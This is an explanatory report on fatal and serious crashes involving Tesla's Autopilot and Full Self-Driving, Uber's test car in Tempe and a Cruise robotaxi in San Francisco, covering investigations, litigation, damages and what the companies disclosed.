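The driver, George McGee, was going home from his office in Boca Raton, about 100 miles away. Card Sound Road has two lanes and little lighting, and it ends at a stop sign and a flashing red light. McGee was trying to book a flight by phone when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

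The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the two sides agreed on most of what the car did. Autopilot's cruise control had limited the speed to 45 mph because the car was not on a highway. McGee overrode the cruise control by pressing the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, while Autosteer continued to steer the car. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled automatic emergency braking.

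The car detected the stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor warned McGee about any of them. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision without indicating why. McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance that takes 11 seconds to cover at 62 mph.

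Autopilot locks out a driver who ignores too many warnings, and Tesla calls this lockout a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often cleared them by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive. He had already had one strikeout on the trip that ended in the crash, and he was one chime away from another.

### Tesla's account

Tesla gave its account of the crash on X in December 2023, in reply to a Washington Post article, and republished it a month later as *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024). Tesla wrote that McGee "took responsibility" and had neither blamed nor sued the company. It quoted his testimony that he was "highly aware" that operating the car safely was his job. It pointed out that he had overridden the 45 mph limit with the accelerator, and that the car had displayed the message "Cruise control will not brake."

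The post's facts about the car were correct, although the message appeared 66 seconds before the crash. McGee's testimony was less helpful to Tesla than the post suggested, because he also said he had believed that Autopilot would stop for a parked car, and that he thought Autopilot, the emergency braking and the collision warning had all malfunctioned. The post did not mention his strikeouts, or that Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads while the software let him use it on Card Sound Road. The NTSB had criticised the same gap between manual and software after the Williston crash.

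At trial Tesla made the stronger claim that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash. In a motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) said it had tested that year's top-rated cars and that none could have avoided a collision in these conditions. Emergency braking at the time was designed to react to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, but the Tahoe was side-on and off the road. Tesla said the plaintiffs never tried to name a car that would have stopped. One of the plaintiffs' experts, the engineer Alan Moore, acknowledged before trial that he had never conclusively said the emergency braking should have activated.

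That is a good answer to the complaint about braking, but the plaintiffs had two others. They said Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and used a camera to check that the driver was watching. By Tesla's count, one car in 2019, the Cadillac CT6, restricted its system to suitable roads, and four used a camera to monitor the driver. Tesla replied that Cadillac's system was different because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and that most carmakers monitored drivers the way Tesla did.

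The defence is also hard to reconcile with what Elon Musk had told the public. In September 2016 he said the car's radar would detect almost anything large or dense, even "an alien spaceship", and start braking without needing to recognise the object. In court Tesla described a much more limited system. McGee said Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy the car. But Florida juries may consider what an ordinary consumer would expect, and Musk's statements could have shaped those expectations.

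### The missing file

Within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed its sensor video and other records into one file, sent it to Tesla and deleted its own copy, according to a timeline that Electrek (2025) drew from the trial transcript. Tesla calls this file a snapshot and can use it to make an "augmented video", which shows what the car's software was recognising and planning at each moment.

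The plaintiffs took more than five years to get it:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 April 2019 | The car uploads the snapshot, and Tesla's server confirms receipt |
| About June 2019 | A police investigator takes the car's two computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician says the data is corrupted |
| From May 2023 | The plaintiffs ask for the crash data and an augmented video. Tesla finds camera video and logs, but no snapshot |
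| May 2024 | Tesla tells the court that it has no more log data |
| August 2024 | The plaintiffs get the two computers from the Florida Highway Patrol |
| October 2024 | Their experts recover the snapshot, along with proof that Tesla received it |

In *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui describe how a hacker known online as greentheonly found the decisive data within minutes by searching a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents on a laptop in a Starbucks near Miami airport. The data was still there because the car had only marked its snapshot for deletion.

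Tesla then admitted that it had the snapshot too, but said it had made an honest mistake. It normally indexes each snapshot under two numbers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. It had searched for both, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent the file. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" and called the episode a "perfect storm". He told the jury that Tesla would "never think about hiding" a recording that showed how much time McGee had to react.

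Some of the evidence makes this explanation harder to accept. The police investigator, David Riso, testified that the technician called the data corrupted before handing back the thumb drive. The technician said he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Moore said that switching it on could start automatic processes that put the snapshot at risk. A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. It is unclear how that fits with Tesla having the data all along, but perhaps someone deleted the packed file and left the separate files that Tesla's system had extracted from it.

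Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled on the dispute in April 2025, three months before the trial, in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). The plaintiffs had asked her to decide the whole case in their favour, or at least to declare the car defective. She refused because she was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information" or deliberately tried to destroy evidence, and because she thought the plaintiffs still had enough time to prepare for trial. But she found that Tesla had been negligent and had caused "needless time, expense, and delay", and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data.

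People on both sides have described this in more definite terms. Electrek wrote of a "lengthy journey of deception and misdirection", and one of the plaintiffs' lawyers said Tesla's conduct could only have been intentional. Tesla said in its motion that the court had found there was no cover-up. Bloom decided only that the plaintiffs had not proved a cover-up, and the standard of proof was very high because they were asking for severe penalties.

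In July 2026 Electrek also wrote that the trial judge had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" conduct. According to Electrek's earlier report, that order came from a different judge, Michael Robinson, in another wrongful death case in Florida.

Even if Tesla made a mistake, the episode undermines Musk's assurance after the Mountain View crash that Tesla always releases critical safety data immediately. In December 2023, Tesla was publicly citing McGee's speed, his use of the accelerator and the message on his display, all of which suggested that the driver was at fault. At that point, the plaintiffs still did not have the file that showed what the car had recognised.

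### What the video showed

In the augmented video that the jury saw, the software detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet. It also planned a path straight through the Tahoe.

Smith said the video proved that an attentive driver could have reacted in time. McGee would have had 11 seconds to react if he had been looking. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, emphasised that the car had not warned McGee that the road was ending.

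At 62 mph, the car covered 170 feet in less than two seconds. A warning at that point would hardly have helped a driver who was reaching for the floor, but immediate automatic braking could have made the crash much less severe. The plaintiffs also said that separate log data showed the radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact, when a warning might have been more useful.

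Tesla replied that the detections came from "shadow mode", software that collected data for future features and could not steer or brake. It said that a car that braked for objects outside its lane would also brake for things that were not there, and might be hit from behind. That trade-off is real, because software can detect an object in one crash and still be too unreliable to control the brakes. It explains why the car did not brake, but not why Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on a road where it could not respond to a stop sign or to the end of the road.

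### From four claims to a verdict

The plaintiffs claimed design defect, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. In June 2025 Bloom granted part of Tesla's request to dismiss the case before trial but denied most of it. The design defect and failure to warn claims went to the jury, along with a request for punitive damages.

According to Marquette University Law School, Bloom thought a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective either because drivers could turn it on where it was not designed to work or because it did too little to make sure they were paying attention. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout after McGee's strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculation, but Bloom let the jury hear it.

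The trial began in July. Tesla had reason to be hopeful because it had won two earlier trials over alleged design flaws, including the first over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. Angulo and Benavides's sister said they had turned down "a lot of money" to settle the case. In August, after deliberating for less than a day, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%.

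The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo. Tesla has to pay only its own share of that, but it has to pay all of the punitive damages:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for all losses | $129 million |
| McGee's share (67%) | $86.43 million |
| Tesla's share (33%) | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | $242.57 million |

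McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs separately. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes, so the appeal could greatly reduce the total even if the finding of fault is upheld.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. One of its main complaints was that the plaintiffs had spent much of the trial on the missing data. According to Tesla, Bloom ruled near the end that its handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, but still let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, later told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. She was not on the jury, and the verdict does not show why the jurors awarded those damages, but if she was right, they punished Tesla for something Bloom had excluded from that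 decision.

Bloom rejected the request in February 2026. She said the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has since settled other suits before trial, including one in September 2026 over a Model S on Autopilot that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

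### The appeal: was McGee the only cause?

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). Business groups and three states filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which insurance and technology trade groups joined, argues that Florida law does not make manufacturers liable for every misuse of their products. McGee was speeding, ignored a stop sign and had his foot on the accelerator. The Chamber says Tesla was punished for offering one safety feature without adding several more, and might have faced less risk of liability if it had offered none. The Chamber expects companies to respond by holding back useful technology.

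The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot encouraged McGee to stop watching the road. Their experts could not prove this. Cummings acknowledged that McGee might have been distracted by his phone without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. But Cummings also thought that the tighter rules in Tesla's 2023 recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because they would have suspended McGee's access to Autopilot that day. This argument is stronger because it relies on his record of strikeouts. He could still have reached for his phone while driving manually, although most people are probably less willing to do that than when the car is steering itself.

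The parties also draw opposite conclusions from the car's detection of McGee's hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. Tesla says this shows that he was in control. But he was looking for his phone during some of that time, which a camera might have detected. The NTSB had pointed out this weakness in Tesla's monitoring after Williston: hands on the wheel don't show that a driver is watching the road.

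Tesla disputes the failure-to-warn claim by arguing that McGee never read the manual and that, under Florida precedent, even an inadequate warning cannot have caused an injury if nobody read it. The Chamber adds that manufacturers need not warn about obvious dangers. Distracted driving is an obvious danger, but the risk that a car with emergency braking will not brake for a parked vehicle is less obvious, and McGee believed that his car would brake.

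Tesla also counted one audible and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before the crash. However, the pretrial order records no alerts between the cruise control message, 66 seconds before the crash, and when Autopilot switched off. So nearly all the warnings must have come more than a minute before McGee reached the junction.

### The appeal: how much punishment?

Florida allows punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The state's courts have compared the required conduct to manslaughter. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that Tesla's conduct fell far short of this standard because the company followed industry standards, worked to reduce misuse and was less at fault than McGee.

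Its best precedent is *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 ruling by a Florida appeals court about the fatal Autopilot crash in Delray Beach. That court rejected punitive damages, finding that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers not to misuse it. Federal courts normally follow such rulings when they apply state law. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it concerned whether a plaintiff could add a claim for punitive damages, not evidence from a full trial. The foundation replies that the plaintiff in *Banner* asked to add the claim only after both sides had finished exchanging evidence. However, Tesla had recorded McGee's repeated misuse of Autopilot and had not significantly restricted his use of it, a more specific fact that favors the Key Largo plaintiffs.

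Even if the jury could award punitive damages, it may have awarded too much. Florida generally caps them at three times compensatory damages. The plaintiffs and Bloom calculated the cap from the full $129 million, which gives $387 million. Tesla's supporters calculate it from Tesla's $42.57 million share, which gives $127.71 million.

To illustrate the problem, the Chamber gives the example of a defendant who is 1% at fault for a $1 million loss. The defendant would owe $10,000 in compensation, but under Bloom's method could owe $3 million in punitive damages, 300 times as much. Both briefs also cite *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds*, a 2023 case in which Florida's Supreme Court compared the punitive award with the defendant's reduced share. As the briefs describe it, the case supports Tesla, and this looks like Tesla's strongest argument.

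Tesla's supporters also rely on the US Constitution, which forbids "grossly excessive" punishment. The US Supreme Court has suggested that when compensation is already substantial, punitive damages should perhaps only equal it. The choice of rule makes a large difference:

| If the Eleventh Circuit decides that | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
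| The cap depends on Tesla's own share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages may only equal Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Florida law allows no punitive damages here | None | $42.57 million |
| Tesla is not liable | None | None |

The Eleventh Circuit could also order a new trial. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the three-to-one cap, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by early December 2026.

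## Two Texas crashes, 2021 and 2026, where investigators supported Tesla's account

Tesla's public account of the Key Largo crash left out much of the evidence that pointed to its own software, but early company statements can also be more accurate than those from police, drivers and reporters. After two fatal crashes in Harris County, Texas, Tesla contradicted the first reports, and the NTSB's evidence supported the company on the main facts.

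After the 2021 crash in Spring, Texas, local officials said nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB has finished investigating that crash. It has not finished investigating the 2026 crash in Katy, where the driver said the car had been driving itself. Data from the Katy crash show that he pressed the accelerator all the way down, but not why he did it or whether the car should have accelerated in response.

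### Spring: was anyone driving?

On the evening of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S travelled about 550 feet before it ran off a residential road at a bend, hit two trees and caught fire. The owner, William Varner, a 59-year-old doctor, and his passenger, Everette Talbot, 69, died. Responders found one man in the front passenger seat and the other in the back.

Constable Mark Herman told the Wall Street Journal that there was "no one at the wheel of that vehicle" but added that his investigation was not complete, according to The Dallas Express. A relative said Varner had climbed into the back seat at the start of the drive, according to Electrek's *Tesla is cleared in highly publicized fatal crash*. Local media described the car as self-driving, though Tesla sold no car that could drive without supervision.

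Elon Musk and Tesla denied that Autopilot was involved and said someone had been driving. Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021) reported that Tesla told investors on a call in late April that a study with investigators had shown Autosteer "did not and could not engage" on that road. ABC13's *Tesla owner seen on video entering driver's seat before fiery crash* (2021) reported that two weeks later the police still insisted the driver's seat had been empty.

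### How the NTSB checked

The fire destroyed the car and damaged its event data recorder, so the NTSB combined several kinds of evidence. Most of the details below come from CBS News' *NTSB solves mystery of deadly Tesla crash*:

- **Video:** A security camera at Varner's home showed both men getting into the front seats before the car left. Even at an average of 30 mph, the car would have covered 550 feet in about 12 seconds, so Varner had very little time to change seats.
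- **The steering wheel:** An impact had bent it, which is what one would expect if the crash threw a driver against it.
- **The recorder:** Investigators managed to recover data for the last five seconds. The accelerator had moved in a way "consistent with driver activity", and the driver's seat belt was fastened. The car reached 67 mph, then hit the second tree at 57 mph.
- **Road trials:** Investigators took a similar car to the same road. Autosteer would not engage because the road had no lane lines. Cruise control did engage, but only up to about 30 mph.

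At first the trials confirmed only part of Tesla's account. In May, the NTSB (2021) reported that Autopilot's cruise control could have been on and warned against drawing conclusions about the cause. Data from the car's recorder later ruled out cruise control by showing that the car had accelerated harder than it did under cruise control in the trials. Shepardson and Jin of Reuters reported that a review of the car's data also found that nobody had used Autopilot while Varner owned the car.

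By October 2021 the NTSB (2021) had concluded that both front seats were occupied when the car crashed. In its February 2023 final report, it said Varner had apparently moved to the back seat after the impact. The constable had therefore made an understandable mistake in inferring where Varner sat during the drive from where his body was afterwards. Tesla knew that Autosteer needs lane lines, which the constable probably didn't know.

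The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as Varner's excessive speed and loss of control while impaired by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines. His blood alcohol level was 0.151, almost twice the Texas limit of 0.08.

Tesla's account of Autopilot was right, but the NTSB doesn't decide liability, so the Dallas Express was wrong to write that Tesla had been "cleared of liability". The crash damaged the car's high-voltage battery, where the fire started, and Varner died from burns and smoke inhalation as well as the impact. The NTSB repeated its advice that makers of electric cars give firefighters clear, standardised instructions. It also argued for technology that detects drunk drivers or limits speed.

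### Katy: what the pedal data confirmed

On 19 June 2026, Michael Butler, a 44-year-old food delivery driver, was in a Tesla Model 3 on Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street with a 30 mph limit. At the end of the street, the car went straight instead of turning, crossed part of a driveway and broke through the front wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76.

Butler told police that the car had been on Autopilot. He later told investigators that he had "passed out", and that the last thing he remembered was being on Highway 6 with Full Self-Driving on, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026).

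Tesla responded on X three days after the crash. Musk wrote that Full Self-Driving "drives slowly through neighborhood streets and this was a high speed crash!" That was only an inference from how the software normally behaves. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, then gave specific data. He wrote that the driver "manually overrode self-driving" with the pedal at 100%, gave the car's speed, and said the pedal was still down after the crash (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

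The preliminary report, the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), came out on 15 July. It supports the most important parts of Elluswamy's account, as do the court documents in Butler's criminal case:

| Elluswamy's claim | NTSB | Court documents, as ABC7 Chicago describes them |
|---|---|---|
| The driver overrode Full Self-Driving | Yes; he had engaged it and then overrode it | Yes, just before the crash |
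| He pressed the accelerator to 100% | Yes | Yes; the pedal was all the way down within six seconds |
| The car reached 73 mph | More than 70 mph | 73 mph |
| The pedal was still down after the crash | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The court documents add that Butler did not press the brake or try to steer away, and that the car had no mechanical problems.

### Where the data came from

The NTSB attributes its figures to "electronic data recovered from the vehicle" but does not say who recovered or decoded the data. Tesla and the Harris County Sheriff's Office are both parties to the investigation, so Tesla's engineers may have helped with this work. County investigators also downloaded crash data themselves. Local outlet Covering Katy News wrote that the NTSB had "independently confirmed" Tesla's account, which may be true, but the NTSB did not say so.

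Tesla explains in a guide for owners that it may receive a car's diagnostic logs, event recorder data and video over the air, which is why Elluswamy could post figures so quickly. The NTSB and Tesla may therefore have used copies of the same measurements. If so, their agreement makes it unlikely that Tesla misquoted the data, but is weaker evidence that the measurements were right.

A log records the signal that the car's computer received from the pedal, so in principle a faulty sensor could make it show a press that never happened. This limit of pedal data also mattered in the dispute over Toyota's throttles. But nobody has published evidence of such a fault in Butler's car, and security video independently shows it going very fast, so the simplest explanation is that he pressed the pedal.

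Tesla also chooses which crashes to explain, so outsiders see pedal data mostly when the company wants to release it. A month earlier, a Model 3 had crashed at 104 mph in Clute, Texas, killing its driver. Police suspected a medical episode. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* reports that Tesla told NHTSA driver assistance was "verified engaged" but redacted the description of the crash and the software version. Tesla had an accusation to answer in Katy and apparently none in Clute, so the difference in disclosure doesn't prove that it was hiding a fault.

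### What "overrode" leaves open

Some press coverage went further than the preliminary report, which states no cause. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that the NTSB had found that the driver, not the software, caused the crash. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*, more cautiously took the findings to suggest that the software was not to blame, but Fortune's headline added that a human had been steering.

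The NTSB did not say whether the driver or the automated system was steering. Overriding the speed control does not necessarily switch off the automated steering. In Key Largo, Autosteer kept steering after the driver pressed the accelerator. The court documents in the Katy case do not fully answer the question either. According to them, the car was supposed to turn left, but the accelerator went down and the steering wheel turned right. The NTSB says traffic at the end of Rose Hollow Lane has to turn right, so the documents may be describing an earlier junction.

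It is also unclear why Butler pressed the pedal. He may have lost consciousness with his foot on it, as his account suggests. Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs, but they may not rule out a simple faint.

Electrek's *Tesla admits FSD was on in fatal Texas crash* (2026) favors another explanation, that the software did something unexpected and Butler hit the wrong pedal while trying to correct it. Drivers do make this mistake, and someone who has been letting the car drive may be slower and clumsier in an emergency. But no public evidence so far shows that the software did anything unexpected, and Butler has not said that it did.

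Investigators have pointed to the driver's internet searches, which included "Tesla FSD too timid". Impatience could explain why a driver would press the accelerator to speed the car up, but it is a much less convincing explanation for keeping the pedal down until the car hit a house.

### Should the car have obeyed?

Even if Tesla is right about the pedal, a car with cameras and driver-assistance software might have detected that it was accelerating towards a house. A car has almost six times as much kinetic energy at 73 mph as at 30 mph, so cutting the power could have made the crash much less severe even if the car had still left the road.

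Letting a driver overrule the software makes sense because the driver remains responsible for the car and may need to accelerate hard to get out of another vehicle's way. Software can also mistake a harmless object for an obstacle. The 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of software that acts on a false reading and keeps counteracting the inputs of the person at the controls.

Tesla has already accepted that its cars should sometimes limit acceleration when the driver presses the pedal. Tessie's *DI a187 pedalMisapplication*, an entry in a third-party index of Tesla alerts, describes a feature that reduces acceleration when the driver presses the pedal hard and the car detects an obstacle ahead with high confidence. The driver can override it by releasing the pedal and pressing again. The index lists the feature for recent Model 3s. In its preliminary report, the NTSB does not say whether the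 feature activated in Katy or whether the car recognised the house. Those facts would be better evidence about the design than the pedal position is.

Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) compares the Katy crash with the one in Key Largo, where the car detected the edge of the road but did not warn the driver or brake. The comparison is reasonable, but the case against Tesla looks harder to make in Katy. Tesla designed Full Self-Driving for residential streets, so the victim's family cannot easily argue that the software should have refused to work there. Flooring the accelerator is also a much stronger command than the Key Largo driver gave.

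### The family's suit and the criminal case

Avila's daughter and son-in-law, Jennifer and Justin Barbour, sued Tesla and Butler within days of the crash. Electrek reported that they accuse Tesla of design defect and failure to warn, and Butler of negligence and gross negligence. They want more than $1 million plus punitive damages, according to The Next Web's *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (2026). The suit also alleges that the system failed to detect the end of the road, according to Transport Topics (2026). The pedal data helps Tesla but does not defeat these claims by itself. The Key Largo jury put a third of the fault on Tesla even though that driver was also pressing the accelerator.

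Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on 1 July, and a judge set bond at $150,000. Such charges are rare, and Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* identifies only one earlier example. In Texas, manslaughter means recklessly causing a death, so the data showing that Butler pressed the accelerator would be much weaker evidence of a crime if he had fainted without warning. He had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026), and was due in court in August. There were no reports of a verdict, or of a ruling in the family's suit, by early December 2026.

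NHTSA has opened a special investigation of the crash, separate from its wider inquiries into Full Self-Driving. By Condon's count, it is one of 46 such investigations involving Tesla's driver assistance in the past decade. The NTSB's final report should take 12 to 24 months, according to Transport Topics, so a finding of probable cause may not come until 2027 or 2028.

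## Automated cars that struck pedestrians: Uber in Tempe, 2018, and Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Tesla could answer most accusations about its software by saying that the driver should have been watching the road. Uber and Cruise could rely less on that defence, because they were developing automated driving systems, which are meant to need no supervision. Uber still had a test operator behind the wheel when its car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car with no one inside ran over a pedestrian and dragged her.

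Uber said very little about its crash, so other people explained it first. Cruise said a lot about the San Francisco crash but left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. She survived, but this report includes the case because few companies have left such a detailed record of what they knew after a crash and whom they told.

### Tempe: others speak for Uber

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental software hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

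Uber offered its condolences, suspended its tests and said it was cooperating with the police. It did not explain what the software had done. The next day Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that Uber was probably not at fault, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows and any driver would have struggled to avoid her.

Suppliers quickly defended their own products. Aptiv, which made parts of Volvo's factory collision-avoidance system, said Uber had switched that system off. Velodyne, which made the car's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), said the lidar could detect Herzberg but that Uber's software was responsible for braking. Mobileye, a rival developer, ran its own software on the police video and reported that the software detected her about one second before impact.

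The investigation largely supported Aptiv's and Velodyne's accounts. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept switching between other labels and never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. According to *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, each switch reset the tracking, so the software lost the history that would have shown her moving into the car's path. Smart Cities Dive reported that the software was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

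The system detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it would slow gently and alert the operator, as it did in this crash.

The car was then travelling at about 40 mph, roughly 70 feet from Herzberg. A car braking hard from that speed needs about 80 feet to stop, so braking at once could have made the impact much less severe. Mobileye's demonstration looks less impressive beside these figures, because its software detected her no earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency.

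Uber said Volvo's automatic braking was incompatible with its own system, according to Streetsblog USA. The NTSB found that Uber removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it. In Volvo's simulations for the investigation, the factory braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The evidence contradicted the police chief's remark. Street lights lit the road, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, told investigators that she had been watching the system's display and had not been using either of her phones. The NTSB concluded in its final report that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Fortune (2019) reported that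 she had been watching a video on it.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little to counter people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. Fortune reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

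Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### San Francisco: why the taxi drove on

Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), had been running driverless taxis in San Francisco since 2021. On the night of 2 October 2023, at the junction of Market Street and 5th Street, a woman crossed against a "Do Not Walk" signal and paused in the left lane. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi in the right lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

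The main source for what followed is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) released together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultants Exponent. Cruise and GM hired the law firm, and Cruise hired Exponent. Exponent reconstructed the crash from the taxi's video and sensor data:

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph without braking |
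| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again, reaching 7.7 mph with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact was. Just before this collision, the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was supposed to get out of traffic by pulling over in the outermost lane.

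The Cruise car was already in that lane, but the software's map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the car drove on to find a better place to stop. It stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction, and not because it had recognised a person. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, since it could have gone on for up to 100 feet or a full block.

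Cruise wrote in a blog post that the taxi "unavoidably struck her". Exponent said, a little more cautiously, that the collision "may not have been avoidable" and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But it also calculated that the taxi could have stopped in time if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before impact, and the Nissan had hit her about two seconds before that. People need two or three seconds to react to a surprise at night, but a computer can react much faster. The software was tracking both the Nissan and the woman but did not account for the possibility that they might collide. Calling the collision unavoidable is therefore fair by the standard of a human driver, but rather generous to a system that Cruise wanted to make "better than human".

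On the second movement, Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

### What Cruise knew and whom it told

The first news reports said a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian and did not mention the Nissan. Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video that proved these reports wrong. Its executives, one of whom wrote that the company was "under siege", became preoccupied with correcting the story.

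At 12:16 am the communications staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". According to Quinn Emanuel, they did not yet know that the car had dragged the pedestrian. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, but that information had not reached them.

At 3:45 am an engineer messaged colleagues that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman beneath it. More than 100 people attended a 6 am meeting where this was discussed, and at 6:28 am staff received a link to a 45-second video showing the movement. At 6:45 am senior leaders considered correcting the company's public statement. They decided against it because, as one participant recalled, "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement".

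By the time of the morning's meetings with officials, then, Cruise's leaders knew what had happened. The table shows what each audience got on 3 October:

| Time | Audience | What Cruise said or showed |
|---|---|---|
| 12:53 am | The public | A statement about the crash, written before its authors knew of the dragging |
| Into the afternoon | Reporters | The "complete stop" line, and a video that ended at the moment of impact |
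| Morning | The mayor's office | The full video over a poor connection, with no mention of the dragging |
| 10:30 am | NHTSA | A video that kept freezing, with no mention of the dragging |
| 11:30 am | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video whose length is in dispute, with no mention of the dragging |
| About 12:30 pm | California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging |
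| 1:40 pm | NHTSA | The full video, uploaded at NHTSA's request |
| 2:37 pm | NHTSA | A written crash report that left out the dragging |
| 3:30 pm | San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | The full video, played clearly several times; Cruise confirmed the movement when officials asked |

Cruise gave reporters its most misleading account. After its leaders knew about the dragging, the company still told Forbes, CNBC, ABC News and others that the car had come to a "complete stop". The car had stopped for about a twentieth of a second, but no reader would have understood the statement that way. The head of communications argued in a message that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Another employee understood that the leaders were against sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

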